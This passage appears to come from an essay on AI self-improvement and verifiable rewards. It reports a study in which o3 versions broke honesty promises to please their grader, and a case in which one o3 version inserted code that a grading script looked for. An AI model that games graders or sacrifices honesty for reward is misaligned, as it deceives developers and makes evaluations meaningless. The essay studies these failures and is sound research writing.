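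Training can also lead a model to put the judge's approval ahead of the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of capability training, before any safety training. A model that tries to please its grader behaves like one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader and developers agree. To separate the two motives, the researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

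| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The documents moved the earlier version by 16 percentage points and the later one by 78. On average, later versions also sided more with the grader in a set of coding tests, where the disagreement was only over matters such as quotation mark style. The result may not apply to a released model with safety training. But it is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency, and a self-improving system would need a lot of reinforcement learning.

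The imitation game rewards the imitator for satisfying its grader, the distinguisher, whereas in most training this is an unwanted side effect. An imitator trained with this reward would become good at predicting which answers the distinguisher will accept, but its score would not show whether it had acquired the ability those answers are meant to demonstrate.

### What a proof or a program can check

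A reward is harder to game if a computer can verify the result. A confident or charming tone has no effect on a proof checker. False answers earned SepaRank's setters extra rewards, but running a puzzle's program exposes such answers. Self-improvement has gone furthest where these checks exist, as in Go, and the Darwin Gödel Machine also depended on them.

These checks are only as good as the criteria people choose for them. One version of o3 found a grading script that looked for an unrelated piece of text-processing code, so it put that code in its answer. A proof can be correct even if its theorem is trivial or isn't what the user meant. Even a perfect Gödel machine would pursue a badly chosen utility function, and Wu and colleagues say their gate can't repair a wrong objective. Zhang and colleagues warn in their Darwin Gödel Machine paper that if benchmarks leave out properties such as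 safety, self-improvement could make misalignment worse over successive generations.

Much valuable work can't be checked by a program, so researchers have to measure something related instead. In their paper on hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues scored paper reviewing by whether an agent predicted the human decision to accept or reject. As they point out, that doesn't measure whether its reviews would be good. The main advantage of an imitation game here is that it can cover reviewing, legal advice or conversation without a program to mark the answers, but these are also the subjects where a distinguisher finds answers hardest to check.

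Having the older versions write tests would be more promising than having them judge identity. Each version could set puzzles that a program can mark, as in the Token Games, and the developer could keep every puzzle that the version or one of its rivals had solved. New versions would then have to solve a collection whose existing puzzles stay the same as new ones are added. In the circular example, version 3 would fail the chess puzzles left by version 1, and imitation would not help it. However, the collection would not measure the quality of version 3's poems.
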